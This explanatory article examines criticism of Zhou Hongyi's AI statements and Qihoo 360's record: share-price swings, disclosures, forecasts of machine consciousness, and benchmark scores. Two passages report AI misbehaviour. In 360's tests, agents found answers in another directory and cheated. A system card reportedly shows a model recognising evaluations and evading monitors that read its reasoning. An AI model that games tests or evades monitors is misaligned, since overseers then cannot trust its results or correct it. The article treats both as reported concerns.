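# Criticism of Zhou Hongyi's AI claims and Qihoo 360's AI record

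## Who Zhou Hongyi is and what the dispute is about

Zhou Hongyi is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded and chairs Qihoo 360, a security and internet company listed in Shanghai as 360 Security Technology and usually called 360. Since early 2023 he has spoken about artificial intelligence at state forums, at product launches and online. He has predicted a new industrial revolution, machines that develop consciousness, and a wave of cyberattacks run by AI. Over the same period, 360 has released a chatbot, an AI search engine, and AI-based office tools and security software. Critics accuse Zhou of promoting his company's shares, exaggerating AI's dangers and overselling 360's products. Zhou says that he is explaining a real change and that he is open about where 360 lags.

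### The company

Zhou sold a search-engine start-up to Yahoo, headed Yahoo China for a time in the 2000s, and founded Qihoo 360 with Qi Xiangdong in 2006, according to Fortune's *This Tech Mogul Got $12 Billion Richer Just By Relocating His Company* (2018). The company left the New York Stock Exchange in 2016 and joined the Shanghai exchange in February 2018 by merging into a listed shell company, formerly a lift maker. The shell's shares rose by as much as 550% after Zhou announced the plan, and his fortune reached 13.6 billion dollars on paper. Zhou gave China's national interest as one reason for the move, while an analyst quoted by Fortune pointed to the higher prices that Chinese investors pay for technology shares. Much of the later argument about AI also concerns national interest and commercial motives.

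Advertising is 360's largest source of revenue. According to the company's 2025 results, printed in China Securities Journal (2026), about half of its 8.69 billion yuan in revenue came from internet advertising, which it sells through its browser, search engine and free security software. Games and paid subscriptions brought in 1.95 billion yuan, security and related work 1.45 billion (a sixth of the total), and devices such as cameras and video doorbells 0.80 billion.

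ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. 360 lost 2.2 billion yuan (about 320 million dollars) that year, its first annual loss since its Shanghai listing, according to *Qihoo 360 makes first loss in five years* (Li, 2023). The company also lost money in each of the next two years.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit or loss for shareholders (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
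| 2022 | 9.52 | −2.20 |
| 2023 | 9.06 | −0.49 |
| 2024 | 7.95 | −1.09 |
| 2025 | 8.69 | 0.26 |
| January–September 2026 | 6.32 | 0.32 |

The older figures come from 360 Security Technology's *2023年年度报告* (2024), its annual report for 2023, and the newest from its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). The recovery is weaker than the last column suggests, because operating costs in 2025 slightly exceeded revenue and the profit came from other items. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest of these was investment income, at 149 million yuan. 360 is in no danger of running out of money, though, as it held about 20 billion yuan in cash at the end of March 2026. In 2023 it spent about a third of its revenue on research.

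### Zhou's public role

Zhou controls 360. In March 2026 he owned 5.35% of its shares directly and voted another 47.10% on behalf of a holding company in liquidation. He was also general manager when the company met investors in April 2025.

Outside the company, Zhou sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body, and since 2024 he has chaired the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum held in Wuzhen. In March 2023 he spoke at a forum organised by a research centre of China's cabinet. Eastmoney's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that he appeared at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as a representative of the security industry.

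Zhou is also an internet celebrity, and he is open about using his fame to promote 360. Headlines collected in DoNews' *周鸿祎* describe a January 2025 promotion in which he offered a hundred electric cars to users of 360's AI search app, and a September 2025 conversation in which he recommended building an audience to pave the way for products and warned that the attention can backfire. The dispute is about whether what he says in this publicity is true.

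### The AI strategy in outline

Two technical terms run through everything 360 has announced. A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can continue and answer text; ChatGPT runs on one. An agent puts such a model to work: it plans a task and carries it out with software tools, for instance by opening files, running code or filling in forms. Zhou likes to call the model the brain and the agent the hands and feet. The main steps were these:

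- February 2023: 360 told investors that it would launch a demonstration product similar to ChatGPT as soon as possible.
- March 2023: Zhou showed a prototype of 360 Zhinao ("360 Smart Brain"), the company's own family of large language models. 360 opened it to the public in September.
- 2024: 360 built the model into its browser and its search engine. AI search reads the pages that a query turns up and writes one answer from them. Nano AI Search, a separate product, came out the same year.
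- August 2025: at the company's twentieth anniversary Zhou announced a strategy called "All In Agent", as Deep News' *360 Group's Zhou Hongyi* (2025) reported.
- March 2026: 360 released 360 Security Lobster, a packaged version of the open-source agent OpenClaw, which Chinese users nickname "the lobster".
- June 2026: Zhou presented Tulongfeng, a system of cooperating agents that searches software for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), and Yitianzhen, a system for automated defence. He offered Tulongfeng as China's answer to Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had restricted in April because of its skill at finding and exploiting such flaws.
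- August 2026: in a letter to all staff, Zhou called the change "restarting the business with AI" and tied managers' annual appraisals to results with AI, according to Yang (2026), in *周鸿祎发布全员信*.

Dou (2023) reported in *Chinese Internet Security Giant 360 Soars on Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot* that 360's shares rose 10% in response to the February 2023 plan, closing at 8.02 yuan on the day of the announcement. Chinese exchanges limit how much a share may rise or fall in one day, and 10% is the limit for 360.

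A company whose share price moves unusually may have to publish a risk announcement, a filing that warns investors about the movement and the facts behind it. Unlike Zhou's speeches and podcasts, 360's filings of this kind come with a guarantee from its directors that they contain no false or misleading statements, and the directors accept legal responsibility for the contents.

### The case against Zhou

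The critics' argument is strongest when it starts from incentives. In February 2023, after a record loss, Qihoo 360 announced a chatbot that was not yet a product. The company's market value rose by roughly five billion yuan in a day, more than twice its loss for all of 2022. Zhou, the chairman, controls more than half the votes and had already seen one announcement multiply a share price in 2017, so he had good reason to notice the effect.

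Critics can point to a pattern. 360 Zhinao followed ChatGPT, Security Lobster followed OpenClaw, and Tulongfeng followed Mythos, each within months of the other product's success. The company also tends to describe itself in superlatives. In its report for 2023, 360 called itself the largest digital security company in the world and placed Zhinao in the first tier of Chinese models. *三六零的业绩持续“稳定* (2024), a newspaper commentary from May of that year, judged that the new model and security businesses were adding little revenue while advertising shrank. Security and related work brought in 1.77 billion yuan in 2023 but only 1.45 billion in 2025, even after some growth that year.

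In November 2026, CFi.CN's *三六零费用管控见效 AI安全登顶全球榜单* (2026) summarised brokers' research that cited Tulongfeng's first place on CyberGym as a reason to value Qihoo 360's shares more highly. CyberGym is a test in which AI systems reproduce known vulnerabilities.

Critics complain that Zhou warns about the dangers of AI while selling the remedy. In TMTPost's October 2026 interview *周鸿祎谈AI*, he said that loss of control over AI is certain and that only other AI systems, which 360 makes, can fight it. He also accused American laboratories of dressing up their safety incidents for publicity and of speeding up development while calling for it to slow down. A critic can apply the same reasoning to a security company like 360. The company has also had lapses of its own. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* describes how it exposed a private key for its packaged agent. A website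 uses such a key, which must stay secret, to prove its identity.

### The case for Zhou

Zhou's defenders can answer much of this from the record. On the day the shares hit the limit, 360 told investors that its technology was for internal use only and was far behind ChatGPT, so anyone who read about the plan could also read this admission. The following month, Zhou said Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, according to China Banking News (2023). His defenders can also argue that he showed the first Zhinao as a prototype and that people should judge its mistakes accordingly.

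Later statements are mixed in the same way. In *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, Ren and Yang (2024) reported Zhou's advice not to underestimate the future of large models or overestimate their present. He said a general model impresses at first but turns out to know nothing about a firm's particular business. He recommended taking a fairly small model, training it further on data from one field, and using it for one job. When an investor asked in April 2025 how Chinese AI compared with American AI, the company named two competitors' models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, as the breakthroughs (360 Security Technology, *关于参加2024年度沪市主板人工智能专题集体业绩说明会情况的公告*, 2025). By October 2026, Zhou was openly saying that 360 does not compete in base models, the large general models on which other products run, and that it had chosen agents and AI security instead.

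His warning about AI also deserves a hearing on its merits, whoever profits from it. In 2023 he expected consciousness to emerge somewhere between GPT-6 and GPT-8. The argument he gave TMTPost three years later needs no consciousness at all:

1. An agent is useless without a goal, so its makers give it one.
2. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the goal. This breeds a tendency to reach it by any means.
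3. When the drive towards the goal is strong, the moral rules that developers have added to the model give way.
4. A long task has many steps, and one of them may harm people even though the agent treats it as a legitimate part of the job.

Zhou gives a small example from 360's own tests, in which agents that found the answers to a task in another directory used them to cheat. He considers this tendency dangerous because agents can now act on real systems through software and find vulnerabilities faster than people, and because a company or a criminal can copy a competent AI hacker a thousand times. He adds that the consequences today would probably not be severe. This argument is much better than the forecast about consciousness and does not depend on that forecast. Its weak point is the word "certain". The steps show how an agent could go wrong, and cheating on a test shows that some do,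 but they don't show how often it happens or how well ordinary safeguards contain it.

### The view in between

Some outside observers, mostly people who study 360's security work, have examined its claims individually. In April 2026 Natto Thoughts, a research group that follows Chinese cybersecurity, examined 360's statement that an AI agent had found close to a thousand unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in Microsoft Office. 360 did not immediately answer questions about the study, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Eugenio Benincasa thought the claims suggested that 360 may have an ability to find flaws similar to that of Mythos. However, OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that experts thought the system speeds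 up separate stages of the research but does not match the reasoning Anthropic describes, and that other researchers have a claim to some of the flaws.

On this view, a company can inflate a number and still have built something that works. Its strength is that it doesn't require judging Zhou's character, but it needs evidence from outside 360, which is often scarce.

The launch of Tulongfeng can be read in very different ways. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) carried a company text in which Zhou declared that the system already had the same capability as Mythos. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that he also put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones. A critic would say the second statement refutes the first. Zhou replies that a well-organised team of agents, with expert knowledge and good tools, can make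 up for a weaker model. That is possible in principle, but only results can show whether 360 has done it.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and a person could side with Zhou on one and against him on the next.

- Did his statements mislead investors? Here it matters what 360 disclosed, when, and how the disclosure compared with what Zhou was saying on stage. A true admission in a filing may not undo a stronger impression from a speech.
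- Were the warnings sound? A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check an argument, but it cannot make the argument wrong. The forecast about consciousness and the later case about agents need separate answers.
- How good are 360's models? Zhou's general praise for Chinese AI says little about Zhinao, whose rivals include the models of Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- Do the security products keep their promises? Customers can put up with a chatbot that makes mistakes. They buy a security product so that they do not have to find the mistakes themselves, and 360 has staked its AI strategy on that kind of trust.

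## Did Zhou's 2023 statements mislead investors or exaggerate the danger?

Qihoo 360's share price rose from about 7 yuan on 1 February 2023 to 18.97 yuan in early April. In between, the company announced a chatbot, and Zhou showed a prototype on stage and warned that ChatGPT could come to threaten the human race. The dates are weaker evidence than one might expect for the connection critics understandably draw between the talk and the price. 360's own filings from those weeks were also unflattering.

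### The rise and the fall

| Date | Event | Closing price (yuan) | Change since 1 February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2023 | 360 announces its chatbot plan | 8.02 | +15% |
| 20 February 2023 | Three days before Zhou's warning about ChatGPT | 11.01 | +57% |
| 30 March 2023 | Day after Zhou shows the prototype | 16.85 | +141% |
| 10 April 2023 | Economic Daily warns of a bubble | 16.74 | +139% |
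| 14 July 2023 | Day after China publishes rules for generative AI | 12.10 | +73% |
| 25 November 2024 | Peak of a month-long rally | 15.24 | +118% |
| Mid-April 2026 | No particular event | 10.99 | +57% |

Qihoo 360's shares rose by the 10% daily limit on 7, 8 and 9 February. Many other stocks were rising too. Baidu gained more than 15% in Hong Kong on the 7th after confirming its own chatbot, as Dou noted. Haitian Ruisheng, which sells training data and had no dealings with OpenAI, reported in a filing of 9 February that its shares had beaten the market by more than 200% in thirty trading days. *ChatGPT还能炒吗* (2023), an article in the state-backed Securities Times (证券时报), reported that shares in the loss-making firm CloudWalk had doubled in eight trading days and that Hanwang's had risen by their daily limit seven days in a row. It also described speculators who bought heavily and sold a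 day or two later.

The prototype had a surprisingly small effect on the share price. Zhou showed it on 29 March and stressed that this was not a product release. The next day the shares hit the daily limit but closed only 2.4% up, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Giant 360 Jumps After Founder Showcases Its Self-Developed ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023). That puts the previous close at about 16.46 yuan, so the price had already more than doubled since 1 February. About half of that gain came after 20 February, a period in which OpenAI released GPT-4 and 360 had no product on sale. Investors may have been buying in expectation of the prototype, which got simple facts wrong, but they were not reacting to its quality.

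On 10 April the Economic Daily, a newspaper affiliated with China's cabinet, published a commentary that found "signs of a valuation bubble" in ChatGPT-related shares. The newspaper said the sector was trading at up to 136 times earnings and called on the authorities to crack down on hype and price manipulation. 360 and the speech-recognition company iFlytek both fell by their 10% limit that day, and three other AI companies fell by 14% to 17%, as Zhang reported in *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning* (2023). A day earlier, 360 had announced that business customers could soon test 360 Zhinao. In July, 360's shares rose 2.5% even though the company forecast its fifth quarterly loss in a row, because new government rules had lifted the whole sector, according to Wei (2023), in *360 Security Rises as China’s New AI Rules Outweigh Quarterly Loss Warning*.

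So news about the sector could outweigh news about 360, but it doesn't explain all of the share price's movement. Li reported that the shares gained 5.49% on the day in June when 360 began public testing of Zhinao. Between 1 February and 10 April they rose 139%, while iFlytek, which has a much longer record in AI, rose 45%. Zhou's fame and 360's low starting price may each account for part of that difference, but the price data cannot separate their effects.

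### What 360 told investors

The company's warnings began immediately. On the evening of 8 February, after the second limit rise, 360 stated that its technology was only slightly better than GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. In its risk announcement of 10 February it added the following:

- Its AI tools, still only for internal use, had no material effect on revenue or profit. Further research would add to its costs.
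- Its technology was a generation behind the version of ChatGPT then available.
- Both the release date and the quality of the planned demonstration product were highly uncertain.
- Several large Chinese internet companies had announced similar plans, so 360's research was not unique.
- It expected to have lost about 2.48 billion yuan in 2022.
- Its price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share, was 69.85, against an industry average of 38.98.

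The last figure was more favourable to 360 than it looks. It matches the company's market value on 8 February divided by its profit for 2021, its most recent profitable year. 360 expected a loss for 2022, so there was no profit to divide by. A careful reader could have worked this out, since the same document stated the expected loss at the top.

360 deserves some credit for this candour, although it probably did not volunteer the warnings. The notice was compulsory, and *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (Shen and Goh) reported that the company issued its caution in response to queries from regulators. Still, the warnings were specific, came within three days of the plan, and covered most of what a hostile analyst would have pointed out.

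Critics have a better case about what investors heard afterwards. On 20 February, 陈 and 刘 (2023) drew on one of Zhou's interviews in a broker's note, *类 ChatGPT能力有望跻身国内第一梯队*, and predicted in its title that 360's chatbot technology would join China's first tier. They cut their forecast for 360's 2023 profit from 1.16 billion yuan to 0.41 billion but kept their "buy" rating, citing the company's advantages in the field of ChatGPT. Three days later, Zhou said that Chinese companies were not as far behind Microsoft and Google as people imagined. In April, 刘, 谢 and colleagues (2023) also recommended buying the shares at 18.97 yuan, about 200 times the profit per share they expected for the year. 360 lost 0.49 billion yuan in 2023.

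These professionals had every opportunity to read the filings and were still far too optimistic. This suggests that a risk announcement can do little to curb optimism when the story is popular and the chairman tells it well. Their optimism does not make Zhou's statements false, however. His remark of 23 February was an opinion about Chinese companies in general, and it is too vague to contradict what 360 had disclosed about its own technology.

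Investors' results depended mostly on when they bought. Leaving aside small dividends, someone who paid 8.02 yuan on the day 360 announced its chatbot plan was 37% ahead in mid-April 2026, while someone who paid 16.85 yuan after the prototype appeared was 35% behind. The people who lost money had therefore bought after the company published its warnings, which weakens the charge that 360 failed to inform them.

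### Regulators, share sales and AI revenue

No regulator is known to have found that 360 or Zhou misled investors about AI. In February 2023 the Shanghai exchange sent formal letters to Haitian Ruisheng and CloudWalk, and the Shenzhen exchange sent one to Hanwang. The Shanghai exchange had written to 360 in November 2022, but judging from the company's reply, that inquiry was about large losses on its investments. The lack of a finding does not prove good conduct, since regulators can miss things or let them pass, but it does mean that the accusation is inferred from the timing.

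Someone who talks up a share usually has to sell it to profit. In a clarification of 6 April 2023, 360 reported that Zhou had promised not to sell any shares for twelve months from 4 April. Another large shareholder promised not to sell for six months, and to sell no more than 1.25% of the company in the six months after that. 360 also denied planning to issue new shares, noting that it had held 21.9 billion yuan in cash in September 2022. The promises came after most of the rise and don't cover February and March, but there is no known sale by Zhou in those months.

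The later record also contains no sign that Zhou used the obvious ways to profit from the 2023 rise in the share price. In August 2024 the investors who had helped him take 360 off the New York exchange voted to liquidate the holding company through which they owned their shares. Zhou did not vote in favour. According to 360's filing on the liquidation, he again promised not to sell for twelve months and agreed to let the other investors use his part of a joint sales quota. When the shares rose 77% in a month that autumn, 360 stated in a filing of 23 November 2024 that its directors, executives and controlling shareholder had not traded. In filings of April 2026 it reported that Zhou controlled 52.45% of the votes, the same as in August 2024 if the company's repurchased shares are excluded. A controlling owner can still benefit from a high share price without selling, and Zhou's fellow investors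 had good reason to want one.

Investors in 2023 were paying for future income from AI, and little of it had arrived by late 2024. In its risk announcement of 26 November 2024, 360 disclosed that consumer products built on Zhinao had directly generated at most 2% of its revenue, or about 112 million yuan, in the first nine months of the year. The figure excludes AI work for businesses and any help that AI gave to advertising, but it is the most direct one available.

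360 Security Technology's annual reports give no separate figure for AI revenue. The closest figure is income from games and subscriptions, which grew from 1.10 billion yuan in 2023 to 1.38 billion in 2024 and 1.95 billion in 2025. Lian Tianlong (2026), in *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点*, a report for the broker Bohai Securities, described rapid growth in the AI services included in that figure. That is real progress, but the figure also includes games, and the company's total revenue was still lower in 2025 than in 2022.

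After a share issue in 2020, 360 earmarked 1.16 billion yuan for an AI research centre. In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, it cut that to 178 million and moved much more money into security research. It could still pay for AI out of its ordinary research budget of about three billion yuan a year, but the cut also helps the critics, because it makes it harder to present the February 2023 plan as the result of a long-standing priority.

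The evidence does not show that Zhou deceived investors. He publicly encouraged enthusiasm for a technology in which his company was weak, when almost any connection with ChatGPT could lift a share price. The company disclosed that weakness in its filings, but people who relied on his speeches got a rosier picture.

### The forecast of a self-aware ChatGPT

Zhou gave his warning about ChatGPT on 23 February 2023. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) summarised a report from the news site The Paper that Zhou thought the program was likely to develop a self-awareness that would threaten humanity within two to three years. ChatGPT's underlying model has hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Zhou argued that a system this large would acquire abilities its designers could not predict. He added that earlier AI had only matched keywords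 to stored answers, whereas ChatGPT answered flexibly, like a person.

The premise is sound, because large models do acquire abilities that nobody planned. But if those abilities are unpredictable, we can't conclude that self-awareness will be one of them, let alone predict when it will appear. Self-awareness also wouldn't necessarily make a machine dangerous, and a machine without it could do great damage in pursuit of a goal. Zhou's own argument of October 2026 depends on this last possibility, since it doesn't require AI to be conscious.

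The three-year period in Zhou's forecast ended in February 2026, and ChatGPT had not become a threat to humanity's survival. Whether it had become self-aware depends on what "self-aware" means. Lin Zuoquan (2025) explains in *人工意识*, a Peking University essay that does not discuss Zhou, that philosophers distinguish two kinds of consciousness. One is felt experience, such as what a lemon's sourness is like to the person tasting it. The other consists of functions such as monitoring oneself, directing attention and reporting on one's own state. If Zhou meant felt experience, his forecast cannot be checked, because nobody has a way to observe it from outside.

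Zhou's forecast looks less foolish if self-awareness is judged by function, which can be tested. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognizing an evaluation is a limited, practical kind of self-awareness that requires no inner life. It matters for safety because developers rely on tests to learn how a model will behave when nobody is testing it, but it is still far from a threat to the species.

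Five weeks after the first warning, Zhou predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species". Jiang quoted the remark in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, from Zhou's official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. This forecast named model generations instead of years, which made it harder to prove wrong. OpenAI has now reached GPT-6, and no one has established that it is conscious, but the forecast has not yet failed because it extends to GPT-8.

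No named expert is known to have replied directly to Zhou's February warning. Many researchers doubt that AI will soon be conscious, but they were not answering him, and others shared his general worry. The objections here are based on his argument and his timeline. He exaggerated, because his premise supported neither the short deadline nor the extreme outcome he warned of.

In the same remarks, Zhou said that criminals could use ChatGPT to write phishing emails and that 360 was working on ways to detect AI-generated attacks. Such attacks were a real danger, and a security company could sell protection against them. 360 had no product against a self-aware machine that threatens humanity, so if that exaggerated fear helped the company, it did so by drawing attention.

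### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies technological risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. One of the letter's questions, whether people should develop non-human minds that might replace them, was close to Zhou's own warning, but he rejected the letter.

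Zhou gave several reasons for continuing AI development in Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). He said GPT would start an industrial revolution more important than the internet. It would raise productivity and make countries more competitive, so China had to catch up. He also said the evolution of AI no longer depended on any individual's will. Although he worked in security himself, he believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, reported that Zhou also thought it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were still two years behind GPT-4.

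The last argument, that it was too early to worry, is hard to reconcile with Zhou's warning. If ChatGPT might threaten humanity in two to three years, the danger could arrive at about the time he expected Chinese companies to match GPT-4. The letter called for a halt only above the level of GPT-4. By Zhou's own estimate, this would have held back the leading American laboratories and left Chinese companies free to catch up, and he said himself that a pause would not hinder China. The proposal should therefore have appealed to someone who took the February forecast seriously, even if they believed that the danger would come from American laboratories whatever China did and that China needed strong AI of its own.

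There were respectable reasons to oppose the letter. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Jiang also quoted, said a pause was unrealistic unless governments stepped in, which he thought would set a terrible precedent. Zhou could have said that he expected the laboratories to ignore the request, and his remark about individual will comes close to this. But he mainly argued for the benefits of AI and for national competition. He seems not to have taken his forecast of a threat to humanity very seriously, and to have used it as a striking thing to say about a technology he wanted China to build as fast as possible.

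His proposals in March 2024 were more modest and easier to defend. As a national political adviser, he told China Daily that he would ask the state to regulate the security risks of AI, such as fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people.

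## How good are 360's models beside those of Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek?

In a comparison by outside researchers in early 2024, 360's own general model was ordinary by Chinese standards and far behind the best models from Baidu and Alibaba. The strongest models that 360's researchers published in 2025 were built on models that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already trained. Zhou has admitted much of this, though he tended to rate his models more highly when he launched them.

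### The prototype of March 2023

Zhou first showed a model in public on 29 March 2023, at a forum on digital security. Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model* gives the fullest account. People had nicknamed the model "Red Boy", after a character in a classic Chinese novel, because Zhou likes to wear red in public. He asked it why he wears red. It replied that people mispronounce his name and that the colour helps them remember it ("Hong" sounds like the Chinese word for red). He also asked what it means when a leader wants you to speak for ten more minutes as a meeting is about to end. Its first answer was to work out exactly when the meeting would finish. After further attempts, its answer was to follow the leader's instructions and prepare the materials carefully.

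The best-remembered mistake came when an audience member asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina. The model answered 100 instead of the correct 102, and gave the same answer when Zhou had it try again.

The timing of this question was unlucky. That morning, Beijing time, Messi had scored three goals against Curaçao, which took his total from 99 to 102, and the headlines were about his hundredth. The model may have repeated one of them. It seems to have had access to the day's news, because it answered a question about pausing GPT-5 with a report on the open letter that had just appeared.

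Lv (2023) recalled in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* that 360's chatbot had failed many times on stage, and Yicai Global reported at the time that it often gave wrong answers. Zhou compared it to a child, repeated that the demonstration was not a product launch, and said 360 would take the chatbot back to the laboratory. He wanted to close the gap with GPT-4 within 24 months.

Richer companies had made similar mistakes in their demonstrations. Fortune (2023) reported that a single error in Google's first chatbot demonstration, in February 2023, had erased billions of dollars of market value. The researcher Dmitri Brereton then found that Microsoft's demonstration had misstated figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap. Two weeks before Zhou's event, Baidu avoided this risk by playing recorded examples of its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Zhou took a bigger risk by letting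 the audience ask questions.

One wrong fact is weak evidence of how a model ranks. Suppose one model answers 70% of factual questions correctly and another 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a single question, the stronger model will do better only 28% of the time. The weaker model will do better 18% of the time, and both will be right or both wrong the other 54%. Ranking models requires hundreds of questions, and every model has to answer the same ones.

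Zhou showed an improved version on 26 April. According to the World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023), it was excellent at multi-turn conversation and "won praise from the industry". The page is a short profile of 360 and doesn't name anyone who gave this praise, so it is weak evidence by itself. However, a later test by outsiders supports the claim about conversation.

### Zhou's estimates of the gap

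In four months, Zhou twice changed his estimate of how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. In February 2023 he thought the gap was smaller than people imagined, and in March he put it at two to three years. On 13 June, when 360 opened Zhinao to public testing, he said he wanted to take back his statement that ChatGPT was two years ahead. Li reported that he now believed Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in many respects and were gaining on GPT-4 much faster than expected, while Lv reported that he simply put them on a par with GPT-3.5.

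The June claim was premature. A month earlier, CLUE (2023), a Chinese group that tests language models, had published results for ten models on multiple-choice questions in Chinese. The best Chinese model, iFlytek's SparkDesk, scored 13 percentage points below GPT-3.5 Turbo and 23 below GPT-4, even though the language should have favoured the Chinese companies. Their models were improving quickly, and the claim covered only "many respects", but a gap of that size is hard to close in a month. Later in 2023, industry insiders in Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023) estimated ChatGPT's lead at a year to a year and a half. By January 2024, the claim had come true for Baidu's and Alibaba's best models.

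Zhou dropped his estimate of a two- or three-year lag on the day he launched a product. The timing looks convenient, because a lag that excuses a prototype's mistakes is bad publicity for a finished product. But he was right about the direction, and he did not claim that 360 was ahead of the others. At another launch, on 31 May, he admitted that Zhinao was not very different from other large models.

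In that interview, in Huanqiu's *360周鸿祎:AI的发展是必然趋势* (2023), Zhou still named two advantages. 360 had selected a lot of high-quality training data, and it had connected the model to its search engine so it could look up recent facts and check its answers. He explained the need for search fairly well, saying that a search engine copies knowledge, while a language model tries to digest it and loses details. For this reason he considered the models fit for entertainment but not yet for law, education or medicine. He went too far in saying that search could avoid the problem of invented answers. Search reduces such errors, but a model can still pick the wrong page or misread what it finds.

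### Scores on the same tests

The most useful comparison comes from three researchers at the University of Hong Kong. Jiang Zhenhui, Li Jiaxin and Miao Xiaoyu (2024), in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, tested fourteen models in Chinese with more than 1,700 questions and instructions. They used three kinds of task:

- General language: conversation, writing, translation, summaries and reasoning. At least three people with a master's degree or higher graded each open answer.
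- School and university subjects: more than 550 school questions and more than 700 university ones, including unpublished university exams that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.
- Safety: more than 200 prompts that tried to draw out harmful or irresponsible answers, again with human graders.

They combined the scores with weights of about 41%, 32% and 27%, which they took from a survey of nine professionals.

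| Rank | Model | Language | Subjects | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu Ernie Bot 4.0 | 80.03 | 73.07 | 68.25 | 74.58 |
| 2 | OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo | 82.59 | 67.82 | 67.25 | 73.66 |
| 3 | Alibaba Qwen 2 | 75.22 | 77.19 | 64.64 | 72.97 |
| 9 | 360 Zhinao | 67.50 | 52.78 | 56.04 | 59.64 |
| 10 | OpenAI GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.96 | 33.17 | 62.72 | 57.35 |

Zhinao finished about 15 points behind Baidu's model and 13 behind Alibaba's. It beat GPT-3.5 overall, but this is weak support for Zhou's claim of the previous June, because it depended on GPT-3.5's very poor results in the Chinese exams. GPT-3.5 was better in general language and in safety. Zhinao also finished just behind ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, although Zhou had said in June 2023 that his own model had tens of billions.

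Zhinao scored 98.93 in conversations of several turns, tying with Baidu for the highest mark among the fourteen models, so the praise for the April demonstration may have been partly deserved. It came thirteenth in answering free questions. It came eleventh in safety, which is awkward for a security company, although the test measured how a chatbot handles bad requests, not how well it protects a computer. The Hong Kong researchers did not test DeepSeek. They caution that small differences between models may not be statistically significant, but the gap between 360 and the two leaders is not small.

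360's own numbers look much better. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that 360 trained on 3.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It averaged 56.15 on standard benchmarks, compared with 41.49 for Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese start-up's model, and 39.80 for DeepSeek-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 53.83 and DeepSeek-7B scored 18.3.

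These results deserve some weight because they come from public tests that others can repeat. They show that 360 could train a competent small model. But 360 chose and ran the comparison itself, and DeepSeek-7B was an early model, very different from the DeepSeek-R1 that made DeepSeek famous eight months later. The Hong Kong researchers also point out that the questions in tests of this type are easy to find online, so they can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. This may not have happened at 360, but the risk is a reason to prefer new questions and outside examiners.

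The company's claim that Zhinao belonged to China's first tier has weaker support. Huanqiu's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布* described a 500-question test, held in the summer of 2023, in which experts from a Peking University institute took part. It reported that Zhinao was firmly in the first tier for basic abilities, and it also recommended 360's search engine and business services. In April 2024, CLUE reviewed a year of its own rankings and placed Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax in the first tier, but not 360, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024).

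360's models are not among the leaders of 2026 either. *No Single King* (2026) lists the top Chinese model families in July as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi, Doubao, GLM and Baidu's Ernie. It adds that DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao models were near the top of that month's rankings from OpenCompass, a Chinese testing project. 360 may be missing because its models scored badly or because it did not compete. By October 2026 Zhou was saying that it had not competed, but nothing in the earlier scores suggests that 360 gave up a leading position.

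### Selling other companies' models

360 had begun to offer its rivals' models well before that. On 31 July 2024 it launched AI Assistant, which lets people choose among models from fifteen outside suppliers inside 360's browser, search engine and security software. *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models* (Sun, 2024) lists Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu and MiniMax among the suppliers.

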